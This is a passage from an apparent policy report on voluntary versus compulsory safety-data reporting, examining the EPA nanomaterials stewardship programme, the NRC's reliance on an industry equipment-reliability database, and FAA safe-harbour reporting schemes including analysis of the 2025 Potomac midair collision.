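With hindsight, a firm that refused to sponsor a chemical had little to fear for years. Fear of a test rule can explain the high rate of sponsorship only if firms in 1998–2000 expected the EPA to act much faster than it did. Other factors probably helped. The agency published a list of the chemicals that lacked a sponsor, the trade bodies had endorsed the programme, and most of the work was summarising existing studies.

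### The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

Nanomaterials raised a new problem because a substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), a review by the agency's Office of Inspector General, notes that some nanomaterials can cross from the blood into the brain, or through the placenta, in ways that larger particles cannot. Some carbon nanotubes look like asbestos fibres, and researchers were asking whether they could cause the same cancer.

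The checks on new chemicals also did not cover many nanomaterials. A firm has to notify the EPA before it makes a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory, but the EPA decided that size alone does not make a chemical new. Carbon nanotubes counted as new, but titanium dioxide, for example, was already on the inventory, so a firm could start selling it as 10-nanometre particles without giving notice.

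In January 2008, the agency opened a voluntary programme to learn about materials already on the market. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) describes its two parts. In the basic part, the agency asked firms to send, within six months, what they knew or could reasonably find out about each material's properties, hazards, uses, exposures and safety precautions. Firms did not have to run tests and could leave parts of the form blank. In the in-depth part, firms would pay for new tests on a few representative materials, following a plan agreed with the EPA.

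Some commenters on the programme's design wanted the EPA to issue compulsory reporting rules at the same time, as an advisory committee had recommended. The EPA chose to wait. It said the data it received in the first six months would be a factor in deciding whether to use its powers, but did not say how much would be enough.

The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade bodies, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. Sixteen companies and associations had replied by the July deadline. By 8 December 2008 the number had risen to 29, covering 123 materials, and seven more had promised to take part. Even if the EPA had approached all 29, fewer than one in five of those it approached had responded. Only four companies joined the in-depth part, and they offered only carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle.

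Nobody had a full list of the nanomaterials on the market, so the EPA used a database of suppliers' products and an inventory of consumer goods to judge how much firms had left out. After excluding new chemicals and materials outside the programme, it counted 1,332 nanomaterials in the suppliers' database alone. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) estimates that firms had failed to report about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale and nearly two-thirds of the chemicals from which those materials were made. These figures are rough because the databases included foreign suppliers and some products made only for research.

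Most of the submissions described what a material was, how it was made and used, and what precautions the firm took. Very few contained studies of the material's toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment, and some had no data on hazards or exposure. Many firms also claimed some information as confidential, which limited what the EPA could publish about individual submissions. Such claims were common in chemical regulation. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported an EPA official's estimate that up to 90% of firms' notices about new chemicals contained one.

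The EPA also doubted whether each participant had reported all its nanomaterials. The programme therefore probably had a selection gap as well as its large participation gap. The agency could not measure the selection gap because it had no complete list of each firm's products.

The EPA wrote that the programme "can be considered successful", since the agency had learned a good deal about the market in less than a year. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that an international testing project had chosen as representative. They also helped the agency to find several firms that should have filed legal notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials. But the EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" and that it would consider compulsory rules. The programme was a useful survey of what firms were making, but its purpose was to give regulation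 a firmer scientific basis, and the EPA needed hazard data for that, which hardly any firms sent.

Britain had a similar experience. Its environment department opened a voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006 and had received 11 submissions by late 2008, nine from industry and two from universities. By then, Canada was preparing a compulsory survey.

Several differences between the nanomaterials programme and the earlier Challenge could explain the weaker response. The EPA had no list of materials to publish, so a firm that stayed away did not leave a visible gap beside a named product. The agency had also not proposed a rule that would apply to firms that refused. Makers of long-established chemicals had many old studies on file, while a company selling a new nanomaterial may never have tested it. It is therefore hard to tell, as in Dye's model, whether a firm that submitted nothing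 was withholding data or had none.

### What a partial response can show

Suppose there are 1,000 nanomaterials on the market, a regulator has data on 100 of them, and 20 of those look hazardous. The total number of hazardous materials could be anywhere from 20, if the other 900 are all safe, to 920, if they are all hazardous. The true share is therefore between 2% and 92%, and the regulator cannot narrow that range from these data without making an assumption about the other 900 materials.

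More generally, let c be the share of materials with data and h the share of those materials that are hazardous. The hazardous share of the whole market can then be anywhere from c·h to c·h + (1 − c), a range of width 1 − c regardless of h. The table keeps h at 20% and varies c. Its second row uses the share of chemicals in the Challenge that had final submissions in 2007, and its third row uses the share for which firms had promised data.

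| Share of materials with data | Lowest possible hazardous share | Highest possible hazardous share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 92% |
| 44% | 9% | 65% |
| 88% | 18% | 30% |

By December 2006 the EPA had run 755 chemicals from the Challenge through an automatic system that sorted them by how far they exceeded set hazard criteria. It put 213 (28%) in the group most in need of further scrutiny. It could not place 272 others, partly because their data were incomplete or ambiguous, and another 10 could have belonged in either of the top two groups. Depending on where these 282 chemicals belonged, the true share in the top group was between 28% and 66%, even among chemicals whose sponsors had sent something.

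A regulator can narrow the range by assuming that the products of firms that did not reply are at least as dangerous as those of firms that did. In the first example, the range then narrows from 2–92% to 20–92%. The unravelling argument gives some support for this assumption, but less when many firms have no results to show.

The upper limit also depends on the participants' honesty, because it assumes that the 80 materials that look safe are safe. If the participants left out studies that found harm, some of those 80 may also be hazardous, and any figure above 2% would be consistent with the data.

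A random sample of the same size would be far more informative. If the regulator chose 100 of the 1,000 materials at random and found 20 to be hazardous, the usual 95% confidence interval for the whole market would run from about 13% to 27%. So a regulator that can compel only a limited amount of testing may learn more by choosing materials at random than by accepting data on many more from volunteers. To do that, it needs a list of the materials on the market and the legal power to require tests on products it has no particular reason to suspect, and in 2008 the EPA had neither for nanomaterials.

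Partial data are much more useful for decisions about a single product. One sound study showing that a material is toxic may justify restricting it, even if many others remain unstudied. At the time of its interim report, the agency had not yet found a submission that justified such action, but it had data on only about a tenth of the market.

### From the failed programme to compulsory reporting

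The EPA ended the nanomaterials programme in December 2009 because of the limited response and began to draft rules. In 2010, GAO warned that nanomaterials might be reaching the market without an adequate check on their risks. Some environmental laws apply only above a certain volume of production or waste. Chemistry World's *US congressional watchdog office warns that nanomaterials may be entering the market* reported that GAO thought those thresholds might be too high for materials that firms make in small amounts.

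When the EPA Office of Inspector General reviewed the matter in December 2011, two proposals under the Toxic Substances Control Act were still awaiting approval from the Office of Management and Budget. One would have required firms to notify the EPA at least 90 days before producing certain new nanomaterials, and the other to report on nanomaterials already in commerce. The inspector general wrote that the EPA would continue to lack the information it needed to judge the risks until such rules were in place.

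The EPA issued a final reporting rule in January 2017, nine years after it opened the voluntary programme. Firms had to report once on the nanomaterials they already made or processed, and on new ones before starting production. They had to state what each material was, how much they produced, how they made and used it, how people or the environment might be exposed, and what they already knew about its effects.

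This rule rested on the EPA's power to demand existing information, which it had used for the orphan chemicals in 2006 and could use without evidence of harm. The agency could therefore have started on a reporting rule in 2008, as some commenters on the voluntary programme had asked. However, the programme took up only two of the nine years, and most of the delay came afterwards, while the agency drafted the rule and got it approved.

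The 2017 rule could reduce the participation gap because firms were legally required to comply. But it did not require any tests, so a company that had never studied its product's toxicity could comply fully without adding to what was known about the hazard. The Act also required firms to report evidence of substantial risk, but only if they already had it.

The inspector general had anticipated part of this problem in a 2011 review, warning that even compulsory reports would leave the EPA dependent on what manufacturers chose to study and reveal. The inspector general added that the agency had no formal process for passing the reports to all the offices that could use them, and that its models for predicting the toxicity of ordinary chemicals might not work for nanomaterials. A senior EPA scientist said that a full set of traditional toxicity studies on one chemical cost about $10 million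 and took five years.

Congress removed much of the Catch-22 when it amended the Act in June 2016. The EPA can now require tests when it needs the data to evaluate a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be harmful or that exposure is substantial. It can also require them by order instead of by rule. It must still explain why it needs the tests and why existing information is not enough, and the Vinyl Institute successfully challenged one such order on grounds of this kind.

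The amendments also changed what happens when data on a new chemical are missing. Previously, a firm could generally start production if the EPA did not act within 90 days of receiving its notice, so missing data tended to favour the firm. The agency must now decide on every new chemical before production begins. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until the firm supplies more.

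## Nuclear plant equipment: an industry database accepted in place of a rule

In February 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule that would have required nuclear power plants to report how reliably their safety equipment worked. Sixteen months later it accepted data from an industry body instead. The NRC was in a stronger position than the EPA had been with nanomaterials, because it licensed every reactor and knew which companies should report, though it could less easily tell how much each company left out.

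### What the NRC wanted to calculate

Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and generators into the probability that the reactor core will be damaged. The NRC's proposed rule, *Reporting Reliability and Availability Information for Risk-significant Systems and Equipment* (1996), explains why existing reports could not supply the figures for these models. The law required plants to report significant events, and an industry database recorded component failures, but neither showed how often plants had called on the equipment or how long it had been out of service.

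A count of failures means little without those numbers. If a generator failed to start twice, its failure rate is 10% if operators tried 20 times and 1% if they tried 200 times. For equipment on standby, the staff paper reproduced in NRC (1997) gives this formula for the chance that it will not work when needed:

Q = q + ½·λ·t + U

Here q is the number of failures to start divided by the number of attempts, λ is the hourly rate at which idle equipment breaks down, t is the time between tests, and U is the share of time the equipment is out of service. The ½ is there because a breakdown goes unnoticed, on average, for half the time between tests.

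Suppose the generator failed twice in 200 attempts, so q is 0.01. If λ is 0.00001 and the plant tests the generator every 720 hours, the second term is 0.0036. If the generator is out of service for 175 hours a year, U is 0.02. The total is about 3.4%, and more than half of it comes from time out of service, which a list of failures to start would not include. Equipment that has to keep running after it starts needs another term that depends on the hours it has run.

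The NRC also worried about when plants did maintenance. A safety system usually has two or more duplicate sets of equipment, called trains, so that one can take over from another. If each of two trains is out of service for 175 hours a year at random times, both will be out together for about 3.5 hours. If the plant services them at the same time, both could be out for the full 175 hours, although the figures for each train would be the same.

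The proposed rule, 10 CFR 50.76, would therefore have required plants to report annually the hours when two or more trains were unavailable at the same time, as well as attempts to start, failures, running hours and time out of service. Plants would have kept the underlying records on site for five years for inspectors to examine. The NRC estimated that this would take 1,375 hours per reactor per year.

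It planned to use the data to choose plants for closer inspection, to decide when a fault needed action across the industry, and to judge requests for less frequent testing. It noted that information about the equipment involved had existed before the accident at Three Mile Island and before an emergency shutdown system failed at the Salem plant, and that this information might have led to preventive action if someone had collected and acted on it.

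### An earlier rule put on hold

In an earlier case, the NRC agreed in December 1980 to develop a compulsory reporting system, partly because the industry's own database was inadequate. A committee ran the database, and few utilities took much part in it. In June 1981 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) decided to take over the database. Nuclear operators had set up INPO after Three Mile Island to raise standards and inspect one another's plants.

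Michelson (1981), in *Integrated Operational Experience Reporting System*, recommended putting the compulsory system on hold. INPO would check each utility's participation during its plant audits, and the NRC could resume work on the rule if the data did not arrive.

Ten years later the NRC still did not have the data it needed. A joint group with the industry recommended changes to the database that would have supplied most of the data, but, according to the NRC, INPO did not act on them. Further talks failed, and in October 1994 the agency began work on a new rule. In June 1995 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), proposed to discuss a voluntary alternative. The possibility of a rule had achieved little before the NRC began writing one, which is when the industry made its serious offers.

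### The offer that replaced the rule

Industry commenters told the NRC that it had underestimated the rule's costs and overestimated its benefits, and that the rule was too burdensome, premature and unnecessary. Industry representatives had also warned that people might misuse the data if it were public. The Office of Management and Budget did not approve the proposed rule and told the NRC to address all the comments when it submitted a final version.

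The industry first offered data from an INPO indicator, the Safety System Performance Indicator (SSPI), which tracked how often a few safety systems were out of service. INPO supplied a sample in October 1996, but when the NRC's staff tried to calculate reliability from it, they could not produce meaningful failure rates, with a few exceptions. In March 1997 the industry improved the offer by adding information to INPO's new database, the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX). Because the NRC tested a sample before accepting, it got more data, though still not everything in the proposed rule.

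| Data | Proposed rule | Offer for systems covered by SSPI | Offer for other important systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Attempts to start | Counted by type | Tests estimated, others counted | Estimated once |
| Running hours | Counted | Counted | Estimated once |
| Unplanned time out of service | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Planned time out of service | Counted | Counted | Not reported |
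| Two trains out together | Counted | Significant cases could be identified | Not reported |

In May 1997, the NRC's staff recommended accepting the offer in SECY-97-101. They estimated that a rule would cost the industry about $50 million more in present value than voluntary reporting. They expected to receive voluntary data in early 1998, but data under a rule no earlier than mid-1999. EPIX also covered many more components than the rule would have, which would help in estimating how often a single cause disables several duplicate parts. The staff thought they could work around the gaps in the data, for example by estimating the number of tests from each plant's required test schedule, but this would make the results less certain.

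The offer also meant that the NRC could justify a rule only by the benefits of what the rule would add to the voluntary data, rather than by the benefits of all the data. An industry can therefore weaken the case for requiring disclosure by volunteering most of the data, even if the missing part is important.

The Commission approved the recommendation on 13 June 1997. Commissioner Rogers (1997), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, liked that the NRC could apply what it learned without writing another rule. Commissioner Dicus (1997), in a response sheet of the same name, approved on several conditions, including that the main users of the data report after a year on whether the approach had worked. In its instructions to staff, the Commission asked only for periodic updates. When the agency formally withdrew the proposed rule on 2 December 1998, NRC (1998) explained that the voluntary approach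 had produced the information sooner than a rule, which could have taken years.

### What the Commission gave up

Under the rule, a plant that left out data would have broken the law, and inspectors could have compared its report with five years of records. The staff acknowledged that the voluntary approach gave them less assurance that reports would be complete and accurate, and that earlier voluntary databases had performed poorly.

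They considered keeping the proposed rule in reserve for a trial period of two to three years, but rejected the idea. They argued that any later rule would concentrate on whatever had gone wrong with the voluntary data, so the NRC would have to start again anyway. The agency kept its general power to make rules, but it gave up a draft it could have made final in about six months, and with it the ability to respond quickly if reporting deteriorated.

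The NRC also lost some control over definitions. A reliability figure depends on what counts as a failure and where one system ends and the next begins. The agency had drafted its own reporting instructions, *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Availability Information for Risk-Significant Systems and Equipment* (1996). After accepting the offer, it joined the EPIX users' group and had to negotiate changes with INPO and the plants. When the NRC later introduced performance indicators for reactors, the instructions for collecting and reporting the data were in a manual published by a trade body (NEI 2001).

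The clearest loss was public access to the data. In 1996 the NRC had said that data behind regulatory decisions should be public and that the data covered by the rule did not appear to qualify for confidential treatment. The next year it accepted that it could release a plant's raw data only in specific circumstances, such as when it needed the data to support a regulatory decision. It could still publish reliability estimates calculated from the data, including those for individual plants.

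### Why complete reporting was plausible

Any plant that did not participate would have been easy to spot, because the United States had little more than a hundred reactors and all their operators belonged to INPO. By 2014 every US plant was reporting to EPIX's successor.

INPO could also pressure its members. It inspected their plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considered its ratings when setting premiums. Operators had reason to care about one another's records, since an accident at one plant could bring new restrictions on all of them.

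Plants needed much of the information themselves. A separate NRC regulation, the maintenance rule, required them to monitor how well their maintenance was working, and the industry had designed EPIX partly to help them comply. The NRC's staff cited this, and the structured menus through which plants entered failures, as reasons to expect better reporting than before. Plants did use the database, and *Summary of Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX) Ad Hoc Working Group* (Brady, 2003) recorded that users were generating about 6,000 reports from it a month.

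The NRC could check some entries against other sources. The law still required plants to report significant events, including emergency system starts, and the staff planned to compare the number of starts with the figures in EPIX. The agency also had resident inspectors at the plants. These checks would work best for conspicuous events, since a pump failure during a routine test might be recorded only in the plant's own files.

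Plants also had a motive to omit such failures, because good figures could help them win less frequent testing and avoid extra attention from the NRC. In 1997 the staff based its confidence on the design of the system, not on an audit of its entries. As late as 2003, Brady wrote that if the agency adopted a planned performance index, it would need to be able to retrieve data to verify a sample.

### Filling the gaps

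Accepting the industry database instead of a rule saved less time than the staff had hoped. Travers (1999), in *Status Report on the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*, reported that the NRC first loaded EPIX data into its reliability database in May 1999, about when a rule might have produced its first reports. By then, the agency was asking the industry for more data on attempts to start equipment and on planned time out of service.

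The plants estimated that these additions would double the work of reporting, from 14 to 28 person-weeks per reactor per year (Brady, 2000, *Summary of the Meetings of the EPIX Reporting Requirements Subcommittee*). At 40 hours a week, the total would be 1,120 hours, not far below the NRC's estimate of 1,375 for the rejected rule. The two figures cover different sets of equipment, but the comparison suggests that much of the saving came from collecting less data. An NEI official added that formal quality-assurance procedures could multiply the cost of the work by as much as two and a half.

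The work involved does not explain all the resistance. The most controversial request, for the time that every train was out of service in every mode of plant operation, would have taken only about one person-week a year to meet. A review group chaired by NEI was also examining the industry's data collection, and the NRC was to explain to the group how it would use the additional data and how it would manage without them.

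In 2003 the industry proposed that plants count the occasions when emergency systems were needed and estimate routine use from six years of earlier reports. The NRC had been asking for data in this form since 1999, so the proposal gave it part of what it wanted. The industry presented the change as a way to reduce its own workload. The planned performance index would use the same figures.

INPO's data became the NRC's main source on equipment reliability. By 2014 INPO was supplying the data every quarter, under contract, to the Idaho National Laboratory, which analysed them for the NRC. The data supported both the performance index and the NRC's risk models.

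### Dependence on a private database

The NRC's own committee of independent expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, objected to this arrangement. Its 1997 letter, *Reporting Reliability and Availability Information for Risk-Significant Systems and Equipment*, warned that a private database would prevent or at least limit independent study of the data. The committee had argued in 1995 that the data should be public. INPO's terms also affected what the NRC could do with its own work. Callan (1997) reported that the agency was sending utilities a database of failures with a shared cause under its agreement with INPO on proprietary data.

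The NRC's staff responded to the committee by proposing a public database that did not name individual plants, and the committee supported the proposal. Such a database is reasonable for finding out how often a type of pump fails across the industry. But, as with a trade body's pooled figures, the public can't see which plant has the worst pumps or which reports suspiciously few failures. The NRC can look for both, and the public has to trust it to do so.

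Dependence on industry data also matters when the industry cites the results. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* reports that more reliable equipment and fewer events that challenge safety systems cut risk at representative plants by a factor of 3 to 7. It attributes the figure to the NRC's own models and data. That source makes the figure more credible than a trade body's calculation, but an outside researcher would need the plants' records to check the reliability data fully.

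The NRC had meanwhile planned general guidelines for using voluntary industry initiatives in regulation, but it dropped the plan in August 2001 (NRC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Voluntary Industry Initiative Program*, 2001). It still works closely with INPO, and the two organisations jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026), the country's account of its nuclear safety under an international convention.

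## Airline safety reporting: protection from punishment in exchange for data

In American aviation, pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and airlines regularly report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, encourages this by promising not to punish most of the mistakes they report, a protection called a safe harbour. These reporting schemes bring in far more reports than the FAA has managed to use. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed 67 people in airspace where pilots had been reporting close calls for years.

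| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the data | Protection | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Anyone in aviation | NASA | The FAA may not use the report for enforcement | Accidents and crimes |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Employees of participating companies | A committee of company, union and FAA | No FAA action or company discipline based on the report | Deliberate or reckless acts, crimes, alcohol, drugs, lies |
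| Flight-data monitoring | Aircraft recorders, automatically | The airline | The FAA does not use the data for enforcement | Crimes and deliberate acts |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines | The FAA | No civil penalty | Deliberate violations and most that the FAA already knows about |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines, the FAA and others | MITRE, a non-profit contractor | MITRE removes names and pools the data | None, as analysts do not judge individual events |

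### NASA as a neutral recipient

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington's Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. The FAA paid for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them.

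The ASRS opened in April 1976. Analysts read each report, remove anything that could identify the person who sent it, and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. They put a selection of reports in a public database. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) gives a monthly average of about 11,000 for 2025. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, while mechanics sent 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

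NASA says the reports contributed to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical stages of flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Staffing has limited what NASA can do with the reports. Some years ago, InvestigateWest found that NASA fully processed only 20% of them, and the system's director said its funding had not risen since 1997.

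### How a committee handles an altitude error

ASAP operates inside individual companies. It began as a trial for pilots at one airline, and 73 airlines were taking part by January 2009. The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement for each group of employees. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules.

Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend to 12,000 feet. The first officer sets the autopilot to 11,000 by mistake, and the captain does not notice. The aircraft has reached 11,400 feet when the controller asks about its altitude, and the crew climb back to 12,000. Both pilots file ASAP reports that evening.

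1. The airline's ASAP manager logs the reports and sends them, with or without names, to a committee made up of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. By law, the committee starts from the presumption that the reports qualify for the programme.
2. The committee checks for grounds to exclude them. It can interview the pilots to find out whether they acted deliberately or recklessly. It must also exclude reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five".
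3. The three members try to reach a consensus, meaning an outcome that each can accept even if it is not their first choice. If they cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept it.
4. In this case they accept both reports and ask the pilots to take extra training in cross-checking altitudes. Once the pilots have completed it, the committee closes the case. The FAA takes no action against them, and their personnel files should not mention the training.

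If a pilot refuses the training, the committee excludes that pilot's report and the FAA may investigate. It can use basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, but it has to gather its own evidence. If the captain had been drinking, the report loses all protection, so the FAA can use the entire report as evidence and the airline can use it for discipline.

The rules also put pressure on reluctant pilots to report. If the captain alone had reported the error, the committee could have invited the first officer to report it too. A first officer who ignored the invitation would face an FAA referral without protection. The controller had also seen the error, so the FAA might have heard about it even if neither pilot had reported it.

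The committee may decide that the real cause was an airline procedure, such as a checklist that distracts pilots while they set the altitude. It can recommend a change, but the airline can decline as long as the ASAP manager records the reason.

### Disputes over discipline and leniency

Delta's pilots ended their ASAP in December 2006, and pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways later did the same. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, attributes this to disagreements about how pilots were treated after reporting. The pilots' union said many pilots saw extra simulator sessions and flying tests as punishment. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline a pilot if it had learned of the event from another source.

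Delta's programme resumed in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. By May, US Airways had restored its own and American was doing so. The FAA's current rules still let an airline discipline employees on independent evidence and let any party withdraw at any time. A dispute between pilots and their employer can therefore cut off the FAA's supply of reports, even if the FAA keeps its own promise.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak in an engine that two pilots were running. The pilots asked for protection within 24 hours. The committee accepted the accident into the programme, and the pilots received warning letters. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the same airline and later gave it confidential information about an inspector's complaint.

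The auditors argued that ASAP should exclude accidents, as the ASRS does. The FAA and the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate every accident anyway, so the government gets little new information in exchange for the protection. The argument is sound, but the FAA's 2020 list of exclusions does not include accidents.

### Flight recorders and airlines' own violations

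In flight-data monitoring, airlines collect data from aircraft recorders and search them for signs of trouble, such as collision warnings, without relying on anyone to report a problem. In the example above, the recorder would show that the aircraft went below 12,000 feet, but the pilots would have to explain why. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

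The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program protects the airline itself, under conditions described in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014). The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate. The airline must stop it at once, report it immediately and plan a lasting fix, including a later check that the fix worked. It generally has to report the violation before the FAA finds out some other way, though the FAA can still accept a report of a violation it learned of through ASAP.

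Ninety-eight per cent of large airlines have used the programme since 2008, but participation has not guaranteed that they fix the problems they disclose. In 2008 the inspector general criticised the FAA for letting Southwest Airlines disclose violations of mandatory safety directives repeatedly without making sure it had dealt with the cause. Nextgov's *IG: FAA needs layers of oversight to fix safety gaps* (2008) reported his warning to Congress that the agency relied "too heavily on self-disclosures".

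The 2014 audit found that some of these weaknesses remained. Of 110 disclosures the auditors examined, 77 had no details of any follow-up inspection, and 42 had too little information to show that the fix was in place and working. One inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones from the same airline. Another airline missed a mandatory battery inspection and promised to upgrade its tracking system, but it did not complete the upgrade and missed another inspection. Its FAA inspectors did not know the upgrade was unfinished.

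The programme worked better when an airline looked for the underlying cause. One carrier disclosed that it had flown an aircraft with an expired battery, traced the error to its parts-tracking system and fixed that system. It had reported no further cases by the time of the audit.

### Pooling the data

Since 2007, ASIAS has combined ASAP reports and flight-recorder data from many airlines with the FAA's own radar data and controllers' reports. MITRE removes the names and gives participants pooled results, which let an airline compare itself with the rest of the industry. Outsiders see much less than participants do, as with the pooled industry data in nuclear power.

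By September 2020, ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021). By 2024, it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and recorder data from over 32 million flights.

The FAA had the data but did not always use them well. The 2021 audit found that the agency had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. The agency also did not give its inspectors national trends that could have helped them oversee airlines. Even the NTSB needs approval from the ASIAS executive board for its requests, which must concern specific airline accidents.

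Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether ASAP reduces errors. In 2009, the DOT Office of Inspector General could not get access to airlines' ASAP records, so it relied on quarterly summaries. The same problems, including altitude deviations, and the same proposed remedies kept reappearing in these summaries. The auditors took this as a sign that a programme was ineffective, but repeated reports could also mean that pilots were still willing to report a common error.

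A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. When ASAP reports from charter operators fell in 2025, the foundation that helps run their programmes suggested that safety might have improved or that employees might be reporting less, according to AIN. For altitude errors, recorder data could help show which explanation is right, because they include deviations that nobody reports.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

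On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with PSA Airlines Flight 5342 as the airliner approached Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found warnings of the danger in several existing datasets.

| Data on airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who could see them | What they contained |
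|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | The pilots' own airlines and ASIAS | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| ASRS reports | The public | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 |
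| Radar data on aircraft separation | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |

Most of the radar encounters were probably not near-collisions. The data do not show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was keeping clear of it, which was a routine way of separating traffic there. But in 85 encounters the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Some of the written reports described problems that investigators later found in the crash, such as helicopters flying too high and controllers handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time. In April 2024 an airline pilot told the ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the aircraft and that controllers had given no warning.

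Mandatory reporting can miss events that voluntary reporting picks up. Controllers filed about eight mandatory reports of these close calls a year, while pilots filed about 18 voluntary ones. The two systems have different criteria, so the gap does not show that controllers broke the rules.

The Army knew least about the problem. It did not take part in ASIAS, and its own near-miss system contained no events near the airport. Pentagon policy required it to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but the programme had no funding. In FAA data examined after the crash, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of route where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures after it found out.

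PSA Airlines had its pilots' reports and pooled ASIAS data that arrived three to six months late, but it could not see the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The collision warnings it tracked were also a poor guide to this danger. An airliner's system stops issuing instructions to climb or descend below 900 feet, and the collision happened lower than that. The system can still announce nearby traffic, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record those announcements for flight-data monitoring. The airport had 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so it looked safer than average by that measure.

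The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had access to nearly all the data. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules and did not classify any as a near midair collision. They did not normally look up voluntary reports about the same events. The FAA had no standard definition of when aircraft were too close. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) noted that different counts of close encounters conflicted.

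After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the section of helicopter route beside it. They later proposed marking danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA did not move the route, and it rejected the markings because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. The group's members could not recall managers explaining why they had turned down the route changes. Price also reported that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. The FAA removed the section beside the airport in March 2025, after the crash.

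The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations was part of the probable cause. It recommended a public database of close encounters, objectively defined, and a process for promptly telling operators when their aircraft are involved in one. The Army's absence was a gap in participation, but the FAA did not need Army reports to see the danger. The reports it already had concerned its own helicopter route and control tower, and no outside regulator was making it respond to them.

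### Mistakes by staff and results that threaten a product

A pilot who reports an altitude error mainly risks a penalty from the FAA or discipline from the airline, and the FAA and the airline can agree in advance to waive these. A company whose tests show that its product is dangerous also risks lost sales, lawsuits and a ban. A regulator can waive its own fines but not injured customers' claims, and it should not promise to leave a dangerous product on the market. In terms of Jovanovic and Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure, a safe harbour would remove only part of the cost of disclosing, and often the smaller part.

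The airlines' disclosure programme shows that companies will report their own failings when the consequences are manageable. The most common disclosures in the 2014 audit were about faulty paperwork, late inspections and maintenance errors. An airline can usually correct these without grounding its fleet, and an FAA inspector might have found them anyway. By contrast, a bad result from a company's private test may be known only to the company.

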